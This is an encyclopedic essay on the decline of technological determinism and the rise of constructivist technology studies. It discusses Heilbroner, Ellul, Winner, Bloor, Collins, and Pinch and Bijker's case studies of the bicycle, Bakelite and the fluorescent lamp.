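# The constructivist turn in technology studies and the eclipse of technological determinism

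## What technological determinists claimed

Technological determinism is a family of views holding that technology develops largely by its own logic and largely shapes the society around it. The best-known statement of it comes from Karl Marx, who wrote in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Versions of the idea were common among twentieth-century economists, anthropologists and social critics. It fell out of favour during the 1980s in science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make science and technology and how both affect society.

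Most of the scholars in technology studies who turned against technological determinism were constructivists. Constructivism in this field is the view that social processes explain a technology's form, meaning and success. Constructivists look at who argued over the technology, what they wanted from it, and whose version prevailed. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* distinguishes a strong form from a mild one and adds actor-network theory, which describes both people and things as actors. *Critical Constructivism*, a later defence of a related position, describes the constructivists' common target as a technology "presumed to follow a unique track based on strict scientific principles".

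### Two theses under one name

Technological determinism combines two logically independent claims, which MacKenzie (1984) labels in *Marx and the Machine*. The first is that machines make history, meaning that technical change causes social change and is its most important cause. The second is the autonomy of technical change, meaning that technical change has no social causes. A looser, more popular version of the second claim is that technical change escapes the control of those who make and use it. In *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, Winner reserves the phrase "naive technological determinism" for the combined view that technology develops solely from an internal dynamic and then shapes society directly.

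Marx's account of the factory in *Capital* shows how machines can matter enormously without being autonomous. As MacKenzie points out, Marx argued there that capitalist social relations shaped large-scale machine production, rather than the reverse. Yet the same book describes the worker as a "mere living appendage" of the machinery. The machine transforms the worker's life, but it does so under an employer's control. The line about the mills is also doubtful history. MacKenzie cites the medievalist Marc Bloch, whose work suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because central water-mills made it easier to exact dues from the peasants.

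A historian can also consistently hold the reverse, that inventions arrive in a set order but societies decide what to do with them. On this view a new device "merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter", a phrase that critics of determinism liked to repeat. Hero of Alexandria, for example, built a small steam device in antiquity, and it remained a toy.

This separation matters when weighing evidence. A study showing that rival groups fought over a machine's design counts against the claim that technology develops autonomously, but it is not evidence about how the machine affected people once they had it.

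### Heilbroner's ordered sequence

The economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued briefly for both theses in *Do Machines Make History?*, an article that renewed the debate among historians of technology, according to Smith (1994) in *Does Technology Drive History?*. Heilbroner began with the order in which technologies appear. He believed that the technical conquest of nature "follows one and only one grand avenue of advance", so a society must pass through the age of the hand-mill before it can reach the steam-mill, and through the age of electricity before it can reach nuclear power. He acknowledged that he knew of no empirical studies on the question, and relied instead on three suggestive observations.

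Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggested to Robert Heilbroner that they work along a common frontier of knowledge rather than making discoveries at random. Technology also seemed to him to advance without sudden leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. Finally, many scientists were willing to predict in general terms what technology would be able to do twenty-five or even fifty years ahead, and he took their confidence as a sign that it develops in an underlying sequence.

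Heilbroner attributed these observations to two constraints. An age can build only what its stock of knowledge and its material skill allow. Watt and Boulton understood steam well enough, but they struggled to fit a piston to a cylinder. Charles Babbage's calculating machine failed because it came too soon. A working technology also needs many other industries that can adapt their products to it. This takes specialised labour and a large stock of capital, which accumulates slowly.

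The constraints are real, but they do not establish a single avenue of advance. They explain why some machines cannot come early. It does not follow that a society able to bore accurate cylinders will build a steam engine, or will build one before it builds something else. In a footnote meant to show that inventions arrive in clusters, Heilbroner himself quotes a count by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan of 21 basically different means of flying and at least eight basic methods of geophysical prospecting. If that count is right, when people learn to fly may be fairly determinate even though the flying machine could take many forms. In another footnote, Heilbroner concedes that modern forecasters project likely functions and avenues of advance rather than the feasibility of specific machines.

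Heilbroner then turned to the effect of machines on society, and confined himself to work. He argued that a technology requires a certain kind of labour force and a certain kind of supervision. Hand-mill technology suited craftsmen who worked variable hours at home or in small shops, while the steam-mill required semiskilled or unskilled operatives at one site, on a schedule set by when the machinery was switched on and off. The master of the handicraft shop accordingly gave way to the factory manager. Heilbroner did not extend this argument to politics, because the Soviet Union called itself socialist but had much the same technical base as old-fashioned capitalism. He thought Marx would have been closer to the truth had he written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He wrote that the computer would surely bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", but that nobody could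 say whether it would bring the latter-day capitalist or the commissar.

Heilbroner qualified the whole argument in the last part of the article. He argued that some societies pursue invention and others do not, and that rewards and policy influence its direction. Interchangeable parts did not catch on in France and England, for lack of government interest or market stimulus, but succeeded in America, where the government backed them and labour was expensive. He added that slave labour seems generally to have inhibited the use of machinery. He therefore treated technology as a "mediating factor", which acts on society while society acts on it, rather than as the prime mover.

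He then gave a historical explanation of why determinism feels so plausible. Capitalism gave inventors a systematic reason to improve production. Markets spread each improvement without anyone deciding on the result, at a time when laissez-faire doctrine discouraged governments from softening the effects. Organised science later added to the pace of change. Technical change therefore came to look like an impersonal force. He concluded that determinism is a problem peculiar to "high capitalism and low socialism", a period when strong forces drive technical change and society has only rudimentary means of guiding them. This was already a social explanation of the autonomy he described.

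### Ellul, Winner and technology out of control

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul had gone much further in *La Technique* (1954), published in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*. He defined "technique" as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. *The Technological System* describes technique as including organisational practices and habits of mind as well as physical devices, so a filing system or a propaganda campaign is as much a part of it as a turbine.

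Ellul's central mechanism was "self-augmentation", in which each technical advance makes others possible, often in distant fields. The internal combustion engine, for example, made the car and the submarine possible. Because the possible combinations multiply, he expected technique as a whole to grow geometrically, even where a particular technique runs into a barrier. He thought individual genius hardly matters, because once the conditions are in place, almost any competent person who works on the problem will find the answer.

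In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) gave the fullest sympathetic reading of Ellul. He shows that Ellul's argument rests on three conditions: people are willing to seek out and adopt innovations, organised communities exist to produce them, and there is a stock of existing techniques to recombine. On this argument, technique is certain to expand where all three hold. Ellul accepted that individuals choose, but he followed Emile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, in treating society as a reality distinct from its members, and he held that private choices cancel out at this level. Winner objected that Ellul merged science with technique and pictured the growth of knowledge as smooth accumulation, when historians were finding conflict and changes of direction. Winner also raises, without fully pressing it against Ellul, the objection that a theorist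 who looks only at the aggregate will naturally lose sight of individuals.

However, participants sometimes described their own work in Ellul's terms. Winner quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg's recollection of hearing about Hiroshima in 1945, while interned with other German scientists. Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, was distraught. Heisenberg argued that Hahn bore no special guilt, since Fermi or Joliot would perhaps have discovered fission a few years later. This is testimony about how replaceable scientists felt, and Heisenberg had a motive to feel that way.

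None of these writers thought that machines have wills. Ellul wrote that technique "pursues its own course" and "tolerates no judgment from without", and critics mocked the idea that machines have volition. Winner read such language as metaphor. People put their skill and judgement into devices and procedures, come to depend on them, and then experience the result as something foreign that seems to make demands. He called the belief that technology is out of control "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and looked for the experience behind it. He also noted its political danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, used runaway technology as a partial excuse for Nazi crimes, and Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms industry, insisted that men may be captives, "but only of other men".

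Winner himself thought the belief mostly reflected "drift", in which many innovations, each adopted for a narrow purpose, interact in ways that nobody planned. His best illustration comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi of northern Finland after snowmobiles arrived in the 1960s. A schoolteacher brought in the first one for fishing trips. Herders soon adopted the machines because they made it possible to round up the reindeer in a single operation. The winter herding that had kept the animals tame then lapsed, and the reindeer went wild. Herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Fuel and repairs required cash, and many families sold their stock and gave up herding. A highly egalitarian community very quickly became unequal, a result that nobody had chosen when the Skolts adopted the snowmobile.

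Drift can occur even when its effects could in principle be foreseen. Winner argued that people could have predicted many of the harms they call unintended but never tried to prevent them, because modern societies count on innovations to do more than their makers intend. He linked drift to what he called the technological imperative, the idea that a device works only if its surroundings change to suit it. A car is useless without roads, fuel and repair shops, so a society that wants cars must supply them all. He stressed that this "has nothing to do with any occult force".

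### Bimber's test, and hard and soft versions

By 1990 the word "determinism" had so many uses that the political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted them into three categories.

In the normative sense, technology governs a society because its members have let efficiency and productivity replace political and ethical debate. Winner observed, for example, that once people rely on electricity, they treat the need to build enough power plants as beyond argument and regard anyone who objects as malicious or mad. In the far stricter nomological sense (from the Greek for law), the state of technology and the laws of nature allow society only one possible future, whatever anybody wants. The anthropologist Leslie White came close to this view when he described culture as three layers, in which technology at the bottom determines social systems, and the two together determine philosophies. The third sense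 concerns unintended consequences, and the Skolt snowmobile is a good example.

Bimber asked whether each sense of technological determinism is determinist, and whether it makes technology the cause. Only the nomological account meets both criteria. The normative account attributes outcomes to attitudes, which people could revise. Unintended consequences follow from all kinds of human action, including wars and tax laws, and the fact that nobody could foresee an outcome is no reason to think it was the only one possible. These criteria exclude most of the people usually called technological determinists, including, in Bimber's judgement, Marx. Winner had also found very few thinkers willing to defend the strongest form of determinism.

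A looser distinction, between hard and soft determinism, has proved more useful for everyday argument. Hard versions leave people little room for choice once a technology exists. Soft versions treat technology as one powerful cause among others. Heilbroner placed himself on the soft side, borrowing the term from the philosopher William James. The two versions also correspond to different meanings of "determine". MacKenzie, following the critic Raymond Williams, notes that the verb can mean to compel from outside, as a court determines a dispute, or to set limits within which people act. Paragas and Lin, in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, go further and place technological and social determinism on a single continuum. The weakness of soft determinism is that almost any historian could accept it. It is a definite claim only when its defender specifies how narrow the limits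 are, and over what period.

### The turn, 1976 to 1987

According to Smith, by 1994 historians who had closely studied the origins of technologies generally saw them as social products, open to democratic control. The main steps towards that position took little more than a decade.

- 1976: David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, published *Knowledge and Social Imagery*. It asked sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause.
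- 1984: Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker extended that rule to working and failed machines in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, the founding paper of the programme known as the social construction of technology (SCOT).
- 1985: Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman edited *The Social Shaping of Technology*, a collection that turned from the effects of technology to the question of what had shaped it in the first place.
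- 1987: Bijker, Thomas Hughes and Pinch edited *The Social Construction of Technological Systems*, which brought sociologists and historians together on cases from Bakelite and synthetic dyes to missile guidance and medical imaging.

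## From explaining scientific beliefs to explaining machines

Constructivists took their method from the sociology of scientific knowledge, which developed in Britain during the 1970s. Earlier sociologists of science had studied norms, careers and rewards, and left the content of theories to the scientists. When they did give a social explanation for a belief, they usually chose a mistaken one, because they assumed that the evidence was enough to explain a true one. Sociologists in the new field dropped that assumption, and constructivists later dropped the similar assumption that a machine's success can be explained by the fact that it works.

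### Bloor's four tenets

David Bloor joined Edinburgh University's Science Studies Unit in the 1960s, after training in mathematics, philosophy and experimental psychology. He gave the name "strong programme" to the approach he set out in *Knowledge and Social Imagery*. Iseda, in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, lists its four tenets:

- **Causality:** sociologists should look for the conditions that bring beliefs about.
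- **Impartiality:** they should explain true beliefs as well as false ones, and rational beliefs as well as irrational ones.
- **Symmetry:** they should explain both with the same types of cause.
- **Reflexivity:** their explanations should apply to sociology too.

A historian can be impartial without being symmetrical. If she explains a true belief by the evidence and a false one by the believer's vanity, she is impartial because she explains both, but she is not symmetrical because she explains them by different kinds of cause.

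Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, illustrate the rule with X-rays and N-rays. X-rays exist, but N-rays, which the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903, do not. It would break the rule to say that physicists accepted X-rays because they are real, but that Blondlot's supporters deceived themselves. Both groups had instruments, trained observers and published reports, and neither had a known answer to check its results against.

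Bloor told Briatte (2007), in *Interview with David Bloor*, that critics had mistaken "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs for a claim that the two are equally valid. His causality tenet also allows for causes other than social ones. Pinch and Bijker stated the programme more strictly, writing that sociologists seek explanations "in the domain of the Social World rather than in the Natural World". They applied this stricter version to technology.

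### Gravitational waves and the experimenters' regress

Harry Collins, a leading figure in a second group of sociologists, at Bath, held a view close to the stricter version. He argued that sociologists should treat the natural world as though it did not affect what scientists perceive. His "empirical programme of relativism" has three stages. The sociologist first shows that the findings in a current scientific controversy are open to more than one interpretation. She then describes the social mechanisms that end the controversy, and finally relates those mechanisms to the wider society. In 1984 Pinch and Bijker acknowledged that nobody had yet carried out the last stage for any contemporary science.

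Collins's best-known case is the search for gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, suspended a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and insulated it from ordinary vibration with lead and rubber. Crystals turned any remaining tremor into an electrical signal. To separate waves from noise, he looked for peaks that occurred at the same time in two bars at different places. He also compared the records after delaying one relative to the other, to see how many coincidences chance alone would produce. In 1969 he reported about seven peaks a day. Many physicists doubted him, partly because so much radiation implied that the universe would soon burn itself up.

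Six other experiments found nothing. According to Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber criticised all six, and Weber's own critics found fault with five of them. Collins (1975), in *The Seven Sexes*, gives a general reason why such replications cannot settle a dispute. Building a sensitive detector takes skill, and experimenters usually show that they have it by getting the right result, but here the right result was in dispute. A good detector would register waves if detectable ones were reaching the Earth, and nothing otherwise. Physicists therefore needed a good detector to find out whether the waves were there, but could not recognise one without already knowing the answer. Collins called this circle the "experimenters' regress".

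Collins asked physicists how they decided whom to believe. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he recalls eight interviews in 1972 and fourteen more in Europe and America. The physicists mentioned the experimenters' honesty and personality, the prestige of their universities, their past failures and even their nationality. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter. Feiten points out that this does not follow, because people may use gossip as a guide even when better evidence is available.

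Most physicists had rejected Weber's claim by 1975, though Weber never gave it up. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins 1981) attributes the rejection to how physicists published their negative results. An experimenter who found nothing could always suspect that she lacked skill. Richard Garwin was the first to publish an unequivocal rejection, and others followed. *Changing Order* (Collins 1985) quotes a member of the group that turned opinion against Weber, who says that an ordinary paper reporting no detection "would have just sunk without trace".

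The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin gives a different account in *Experiment in Physics* (1998), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that lists specific reasons for disbelieving Weber. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between two data sets that were in fact recorded four hours apart. His critics exchanged data and programs, and still found nothing when they analysed their own data by his preferred method. They also calibrated their detectors by injecting pulses of known energy. Their detectors registered the pulses, but Weber could not detect such pulses with his own procedure.

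Collins replied that calibrating with an artificial pulse assumes that the pulse acts on the bar as a gravitational wave would. One physicist challenged this assumption because the pulse struck one end of the bar, while a wave would act on all of it. But the programming error and the four-hour gap remain even if this doubt is justified. Franklin makes a convincing case that physicists had good reasons for their verdict, even though no formal rule dictated it. Collins is also right on the narrower point that no single replication could have settled the dispute.

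In a later exchange, Collins said he had never called the physicists unreasonable, but that "reasonableness" is itself a social category. Iseda observes that "social" has two meanings in this literature. It can refer to influences from outside the science, such as nationality or prestige, or to the fact that scientists reach their conclusions together. In the second sense, a result can be both thoroughly social and a rational response to the evidence.

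### From "it is true" to "it works"

People often answer sociologists of science by pointing out that aeroplanes fly. If scientific facts are social constructions, it is hard to see why machines built on them should work. One possible answer is that good technology can rest on false science. Pinch and Bijker thought this inadequate, because it still leaves the success of the technology unexplained. They proposed to treat technology as a social construction as well. Their argument can be set out in three steps:

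1. People call a belief true when the dispute about it is over, so its truth cannot explain how the dispute ended.
2. In the same way, people say that a machine works when they have agreed on what it should do and that it does it.
3. The fact that a machine works therefore cannot explain why it won. It is part of what historians have to explain.

Pinch and Bijker wrote that the success of an artefact should be "the explanandum, not the explanans", meaning the thing to be explained rather than the explanation. As evidence that historians were neglecting failure, they cited a count that found only nine articles on failed innovations in 25 volumes of the journal *Technology and Culture*.

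Pinch and Bijker use the example of Bakelite, an early synthetic plastic. Many histories begin with its excellent properties, as if these were enough to explain its success. Yet for about ten years after Leo Baekeland published his process in 1909, few people recognised its value, and the market outlook for synthetic plastics worsened during the First World War. In 1918 suppliers dumped wartime stocks of phenol, one of its ingredients, and Bakelite became cheap enough to compete with materials such as celluloid. Pinch and Bijker doubt whether it would have become so prominent without the cheap phenol.

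The Bakelite case shows that a good product can languish, so technical merit is not enough to explain success, but the case does not rule out merit as part of the explanation. Cheap phenol helped Bakelite only because the resin could already do jobs that buyers wanted done. The argument's weak point is its second step, which combines what a machine is for with whether it works. People have to agree on the machine's purpose, but whether it serves that purpose may be a separate matter, which they can often check before the competition is settled.

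Collins provides a good test of this in his account of Harrison, a scientist who tried to build two TEA lasers. Harrison had experience with such lasers and excellent contacts among the experts. Everyone agreed that the design should work, but he still had great difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he eventually found errors in his apparatus, and the lasers worked once he corrected them.

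A historian who follows the strict rule can explain why Harrison expected success and why he persisted, but she cannot say that the lasers failed because of the faults he later corrected. Without mentioning those faults, she has no good explanation for why a laser worked only after the repair. Harrison's contacts and ambitions had not changed, and his new knowledge was about where the faults lay.

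Collins conceded that with lasers there was "never any doubt about when one was working and when it was not", since a working laser could vaporise concrete. The experimenters' regress therefore arises only when people lack an agreed and visible sign of success. Weber's bar had no such sign, but many ordinary machines, such as pumps and looms, are more like the laser.

### A rule of method or a claim about the world

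Symmetry can be a rule about how to do research or a claim about causes. Researchers who follow the rule set aside what everyone now knows about the winner, which is useful because it makes them study the period when the outcome was still uncertain. The claim is that the physical properties of things have little to do with which beliefs and machines prevail.

In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, the philosopher Philip Brey reports that constructivists defend the rule in two ways. First, they say researchers should stay neutral because they have no independent access to the world and so cannot check what scientists and engineers claim about it. Second, they say neutrality is safe because the world probably plays little or no part in settling controversies. This second defence is a claim about causes, and studies that follow the rule cannot test it. If a researcher decides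 in advance to cite only social causes, her failure to find technical ones is not evidence against them. Pinch and Bijker blurred the distinction between a method and a claim about causes when they first proposed symmetry as a method and then announced that sociologists had shown scientific knowledge to be "thoroughly socially constituted".

Brey's three kinds of constructivism differ mainly in how they handle the rule:

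- **Strong constructivism** includes Pinch and Bijker's programme and the work of Collins. Researchers avoid all reference to the real properties of a technology. They do not call a machine efficient, or explain its sales by what it can do.
- **Mild constructivism**, also known as social shaping, includes the work of MacKenzie and Wajcman. Researchers study social influences on design, but they accept that other causes matter too and that machines have properties and effects, usually within a particular social setting.
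- **Actor-network theory** gives natural forces and devices the same kind of explanatory role as people.

Only strong constructivists need to conclude that a technology's working cannot explain its success. A mild constructivist can say that Harrison's lasers failed because they were faulty, and that Bakelite sold because it was useful and cheap. She can still reject the claim that technical change is autonomous, since finding some social causes is enough to refute it. The strong version adds nothing to the argument against autonomy and is much harder to defend.

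### Beliefs, bridges and tests

A natural objection to this comparison is that a badly designed bridge may collapse regardless of what the people using it think about engineering, while physicists could be wrong about gravitational waves for years without anyone outside the field noticing. Iseda makes a similar point about aeroplanes, which would not fly if designers replaced aerodynamics with crystal-ball gazing.

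Constructivists can reply that laboratory beliefs meet physical resistance too. The sociologist Andrew Pickering studied the physicist Giacomo Morpurgo's search for free quarks, which would carry a fraction of the electron's charge. Morpurgo's apparatus first gave a continuous spread of charges, which fitted neither of the theories he was considering. After he moved its plates further apart, he obtained only whole-number charges. Pickering called such setbacks "resistance" and wrote that outcomes "depend on how the world is". This reply makes explaining a belief more like explaining a bridge, but only by including the material world in the explanation, which strong constructivists wanted to avoid.

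Their better reply is that a test of whether a machine works also depends on agreed criteria. Before engineers can declare a bridge sound, someone has to decide how much load it must carry, for how long, and with what margin of safety. The engineers must also accept that the test resembles real use. MacKenzie argued in a 1989 essay on missile accuracy that a determined critic can always find a reason to dispute a test result. A test flight differs from a wartime launch, so a general who relies on test flights must judge that the two are similar enough.

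This reply shows only that people choose the test. A bridge may still collapse under whatever load engineers agree to test it with. The choice of test matters most when people want different things from the same machine. Klein and Kleinman note in *The Social Construction of Technology* that social groups may then define a working technology differently, as Pinch and Bijker argued in the case of the high-wheeled bicycle.

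## Interpretive flexibility, closure and stabilization

Pinch and Bijker developed their method by studying the high-wheeled bicycle, known as the Ordinary and later nicknamed the penny-farthing. In the 1870s a bicycle's pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn, and makers built front wheels as much as five feet across. The rider sat almost directly above the front axle, and a rut or a stone could pitch him over the handlebars. By the end of the 1890s the standard bicycle had low wheels, a chain driving the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air-filled tyres. Pinch and Bijker wanted to explain this change without assuming that the later machine won because it was better.

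### Groups and their problems

The researcher begins by looking for "relevant social groups", meaning sets of people who attach the same meaning to an artefact. In *The Social Construction of Fluorescent Lighting*, Bijker (1992) calls his method for finding them "historical snowballing". The researcher reads the documents, notes every person and group mentioned, follows up each one, and stops when no new names appear. Bijker admits that nobody carries out this process completely, and that researchers rely on intuition when deciding whether to split or merge groups.

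Bijker's own intuition had once misled him. In 1984 he and Pinch gave the fluorescent lamp as an obvious case where historians need not treat women as a separate group. He later found that a Westinghouse executive had written that acceptance of the lamp in the home would "depend directly upon the housewife".

The next step is to list the problems that each group saw in the artefact. For the Ordinary, the list runs roughly as follows:

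| Group | What they saw in the Ordinary |
|---|---|
| Young men "of means and nerve" | A fast machine for sport and display, with danger as part of the appeal |
| Women | A risk of falling, and a conflict with rules about dress and modesty |
| Elderly men | A risk of falling |
| Racing cyclists | Speed, with little concern about vibration |
| Opponents of cycling | A nuisance on the road |

Each problem could have several solutions, and some were not mechanical. A maker could help women by redesigning the bicycle, but a change in attitudes to women wearing trousers would also have removed part of the problem. In the meantime, women who wanted to cycle largely had to use tricycles, as the sociologist Robert Keel notes in his teaching summary of the case.

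Pinch and Bijker concluded that the Ordinary could be understood in more than one way, which they called its "interpretative flexibility" (later writers usually say "interpretive"). Young men saw it as a "macho machine", while women and elderly men saw it as unsafe. Pinch and Bijker claimed that such differences affect design as well as taste, because people who disagree about what is wrong with a machine will build different machines to fix it. *Social Construction of Technology*, an encyclopedia entry on the programme, reports that Pinch and the historian Ronald Kline regard interpretive flexibility as the programme's distinguishing feature.

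The evidence from the Ordinary supports a somewhat weaker version of interpretive flexibility. All the groups seem to have agreed that the bicycle was fast and that it threw its riders, but they disagreed about whether the danger was a fault. The flexibility was therefore in how they valued a physical property that none of them disputed. That property also limited the remedies open to designers, who had to lower the rider or move him back.

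### How one design became "the bicycle"

Designers tried both. The Facile had a lower front wheel, which the rider drove with levers. The Xtraordinary kept the high wheel but sloped the front fork back, so the rider sat further behind the axle. The American Star put the small wheel in front. In 1879 Harry Lawson brought out the Bicyclette, which had a chain driving the rear wheel, and in 1885 John Kemp Starley introduced the Rover, a low machine that many other makers copied.

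The Bicyclette sold badly, while several machines now remembered as dead ends found buyers. This history does not fit the line that is easy to draw in hindsight, from the Ordinary through the Bicyclette to the modern bicycle. Pinch and Bijker replaced that line with a branching diagram, in which designers produce variants and social groups select among them. On their account, the safety bicycle emerged over nineteen years, from 1879 to 1898, and had no single moment of invention.

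Closure is the end of such a dispute, when the groups no longer see an open problem. Pinch and Bijker described two ways this can happen.

**Rhetorical closure** occurs when people come to believe that a problem has gone away, whether or not anyone has solved it. "The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts" uses the example of an advertisement for the Facile bicycle, which promised "almost absolute safety". Engineers of the time knew that the rider still sat high and well forward. The advertisement is good evidence that a firm tried to close the question, but not that it succeeded. Makers kept introducing safer machines for years, which suggests that many buyers were unconvinced.

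**Closure by redefinition of the problem** is supported by a much better example. John Boyd Dunlop, a vet in Belfast, patented his air-filled tyre in 1888 as a cure for vibration. Vibration troubled people who rode low-wheeled machines, but racing cyclists did not see it as a problem, and many people thought the fat tyres ugly. Opinion changed when riders on air tyres began to win races. According to the Online Bicycle Museum's *The Pneumatic Tyre*, Willie Hume, captain of a Belfast cycling club, won all four events at a college sports meeting on 18 May 1889, and then all but one of the cycling events at a meeting in Liverpool. Racers now accepted the tyre as a solution to the problem of speed.

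*Cycling Corner*, a 1901 column in IceniCAM's archive, tells much the same story. It states that Dunlop had been trying to make riding more comfortable, and that the gain in speed was an accident that "surprised everybody". The columnist adds that designers adopted the chain drive for safety and were astonished to find that it also made bicycles much faster. This complicates Pinch and Bijker's account. If the chain had already made low machines fast, racers had a reason to take them up before the air tyre arrived, and the tyre probably completed a change that was already under way.

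Redefinition is also hard to reconcile with the symmetry principle, which in its strict form forbids a historian to cite what a machine can do as a reason for its success. Racing cyclists changed their minds about air tyres because men riding on them won races. Like the working laser in Collins's account, the result of a race is visible to everyone present, and few will dispute it. The explanation is partly social, since racers cared about speed and had the standing to influence other cyclists, but it also depends on the air tyre being faster.

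### Closure, stabilization and technological frames

Pinch and Bijker at first used "closure" and "stabilization" almost interchangeably. Bijker separated them in *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* (1995). Closure takes place between groups, when their competing readings of an artefact give way to one, whereas stabilization takes place within a group and comes in degrees.

Bijker measured stabilization by how much explanation people attach to an artefact's name. Writers in the 1880s had to specify that the new machine had low wheels and a chain drive to the rear wheel. As these features became familiar, writers dropped them one at a time. After about 1898 they could write "safety bicycle", and eventually just "bicycle", and expect readers to know the rest. An artefact can therefore be fully stable for its makers while another group has barely heard of it. A researcher can also follow the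 process through dated texts without having to date the end of the dispute.

Bijker also introduced the "technological frame" to explain why members of a group tend to think alike. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, quotes his definition, which lists current theories, tacit knowledge, engineering practice, testing procedures, goals, and ways of handling and using the artefact. A frame forms around an artefact as people work with it, and then guides how they see the next problem. Individuals belong to a frame more or less strongly, and Bijker called this their degree of "inclusion". *Rethinking the Social Construction of Technology through 'Following the Actors'* presents the frame as Bijker's 1995 reply to critics who thought that he and Pinch had neglected class, institutions and economic systems, but he had been using the term since 1987, in his work on Bakelite.

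### The fluorescent lamp

Bijker's study of the fluorescent lamp concerns an industry dominated by two firms, unlike the bicycle trade, which had many small makers and a mass of buyers. General Electric controlled about 90 per cent of the American market for incandescent bulbs through its patents and shared its "Mazda" trademark with Westinghouse. The two "Mazda companies" worked closely with the electricity utilities, which advertised and sold Mazda bulbs. In return, the lamp makers promoted their products in ways that increased electricity use.

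General Electric and Westinghouse launched the fluorescent lamp on 21 April 1938 as a source of coloured light, because the organisers of forthcoming World's Fairs wanted coloured illumination. A General Electric engineer admitted that the organisers would have used a rival's tubes if his company had not supplied its own. Within six months, advertisements were promising "indoor daylight at last" and enormous savings in current. The utilities now saw the lamp as a different product, one that threatened their sales. According to an internal Westinghouse memorandum of July 1939, the utility received 80 cents of every dollar that a user spent on incandescent lighting, and the lamp supplier received 4. With fluorescent lighting, the utility received 44 cents and the lamp supplier 24, on assumptions chosen to be unfavourable to fluorescent lighting.

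The utilities argued that the new lamp was suitable only for tinted light and special purposes. The Mazda companies wanted to sell it for general use, and they faced competition from Hygrade Sylvania. That company had about 5.5 per cent of the incandescent market, but it claimed patents of its own and soon held 20 per cent of the fluorescent market.

Representatives of the two sides met on 24 and 25 April 1939 at General Electric's lamp headquarters at Nela Park, in Cleveland. They agreed not to promote fluorescent lamps for general lighting until equipment that gave 50 to 100 footcandles was available. Footcandles measure the light falling on a surface, and typical incandescent lighting then gave about 15. A room lit to the new level would use so much electricity that the utilities would lose little or nothing. Bijker calls this "high-intensity" lamp a third artefact, which the participants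 designed at a conference table before anyone had built one. A week later General Electric told its staff in a policy statement not to present the lamp as a way to reduce lighting costs.

The utilities then changed their ideas to fit the lamp. Two days after the conference, a laboratory they owned drafted an argument that human eyes had evolved in bright daylight, so people would be dissatisfied with daylight-coloured light at low levels. A later report claimed that the eye functions more naturally above 100 footcandles. A utility committee drew up a standard method for comparing costs that gave full weight to the price of lamps and fittings. General Electric eventually produced a range of higher-wattage tubes. Bijker argues that the lamp then changed society by making bright offices normal. After 1974, he notes, managers could remove up to half the original tubes without harming clerks'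 working conditions.

Technological frames help explain the utilities' response. The utilities thought of themselves as teachers of the public, so they treated a threat to their sales as a problem of advertising and education instead of immediately pressing for technical standards. Inclusion helps explain who broke ranks, since they tended to be people who had not been at Nela Park. A General Electric sales subsidiary listed fittings without shields, which gave more light for the same current, and one utility executive rejected the agreement as too weak.

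The rest of the explanation is financial. More light per room suited both the utilities, which wanted to sell current, and the lamp makers, which depended on replacement sales. Replacements had brought in 93 per cent of the lamp makers' business, but the new tubes lasted so long that a first sale might be almost the last. Ward Harrison of General Electric told the utilities that his company could hope to sell enough renewals only if the usual level of lighting were at least doubled.

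Bijker took most of his evidence from a 1942 Senate hearing, where a government antitrust lawyer had submitted the companies' letters. He acknowledged some bias in the hearings but relied on the original documents. The lawyer, however, chose exhibits that suggested collusion and had little reason to include evidence of what engineers could or could not make. The letters do show that two groups of managers set the level of light that the industry would promote, and that efficiency alone favored a different level. They give much less support to the idea that there were three different lamps. The tube's efficiency, which had alarmed the utilities, was the one thing that did not change with the interpretation.

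### Designs that reopen

Bijker's lamp acquired its lasting form after its launch. Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch went further in a 1996 article on the car in the rural United States, describing how users overturned a meaning that had seemed settled. Many farmers at first detested cars, which scared horses and killed livestock, and some ploughed up roads or strung barbed wire across them. Once farmers began to buy cars themselves, they used them to power machines. A farmer could jack up the back of a Model T, run a belt from a rear wheel, and drive a corn sheller, a saw, a pump or a washing machine.

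City buyers and manufacturers already assumed that a car was for carrying passengers. Farmers also saw it as a stationary engine, and small firms began to sell kits for using it as one. This use declined as farmers acquired tractors, pickup trucks and mains electricity. Kline and Pinch concluded that users can bring back interpretive flexibility after closure, without help from engineers.

The farmers reopened the question of what a car was for, but they did much less to change its form, since they used the engine and driven wheels as Ford had built them. A design's form can evidently be settled while its use is still open, so the term "closure" is ambiguous unless the historian specifies which she means.

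Rosen argues that even the shape of the mountain bike may never settle. In the early 1970s, riders in Marin County, California, began racing down Mount Tamalpais on old Schwinn children's bicycles. They fitted these "clunkers" with motorcycle brake levers, modern gears and the fattest tyres they could find. Commercial production started in 1979, and by 1990 mountain bikes made up between 50 and 60 per cent of British cycle sales.

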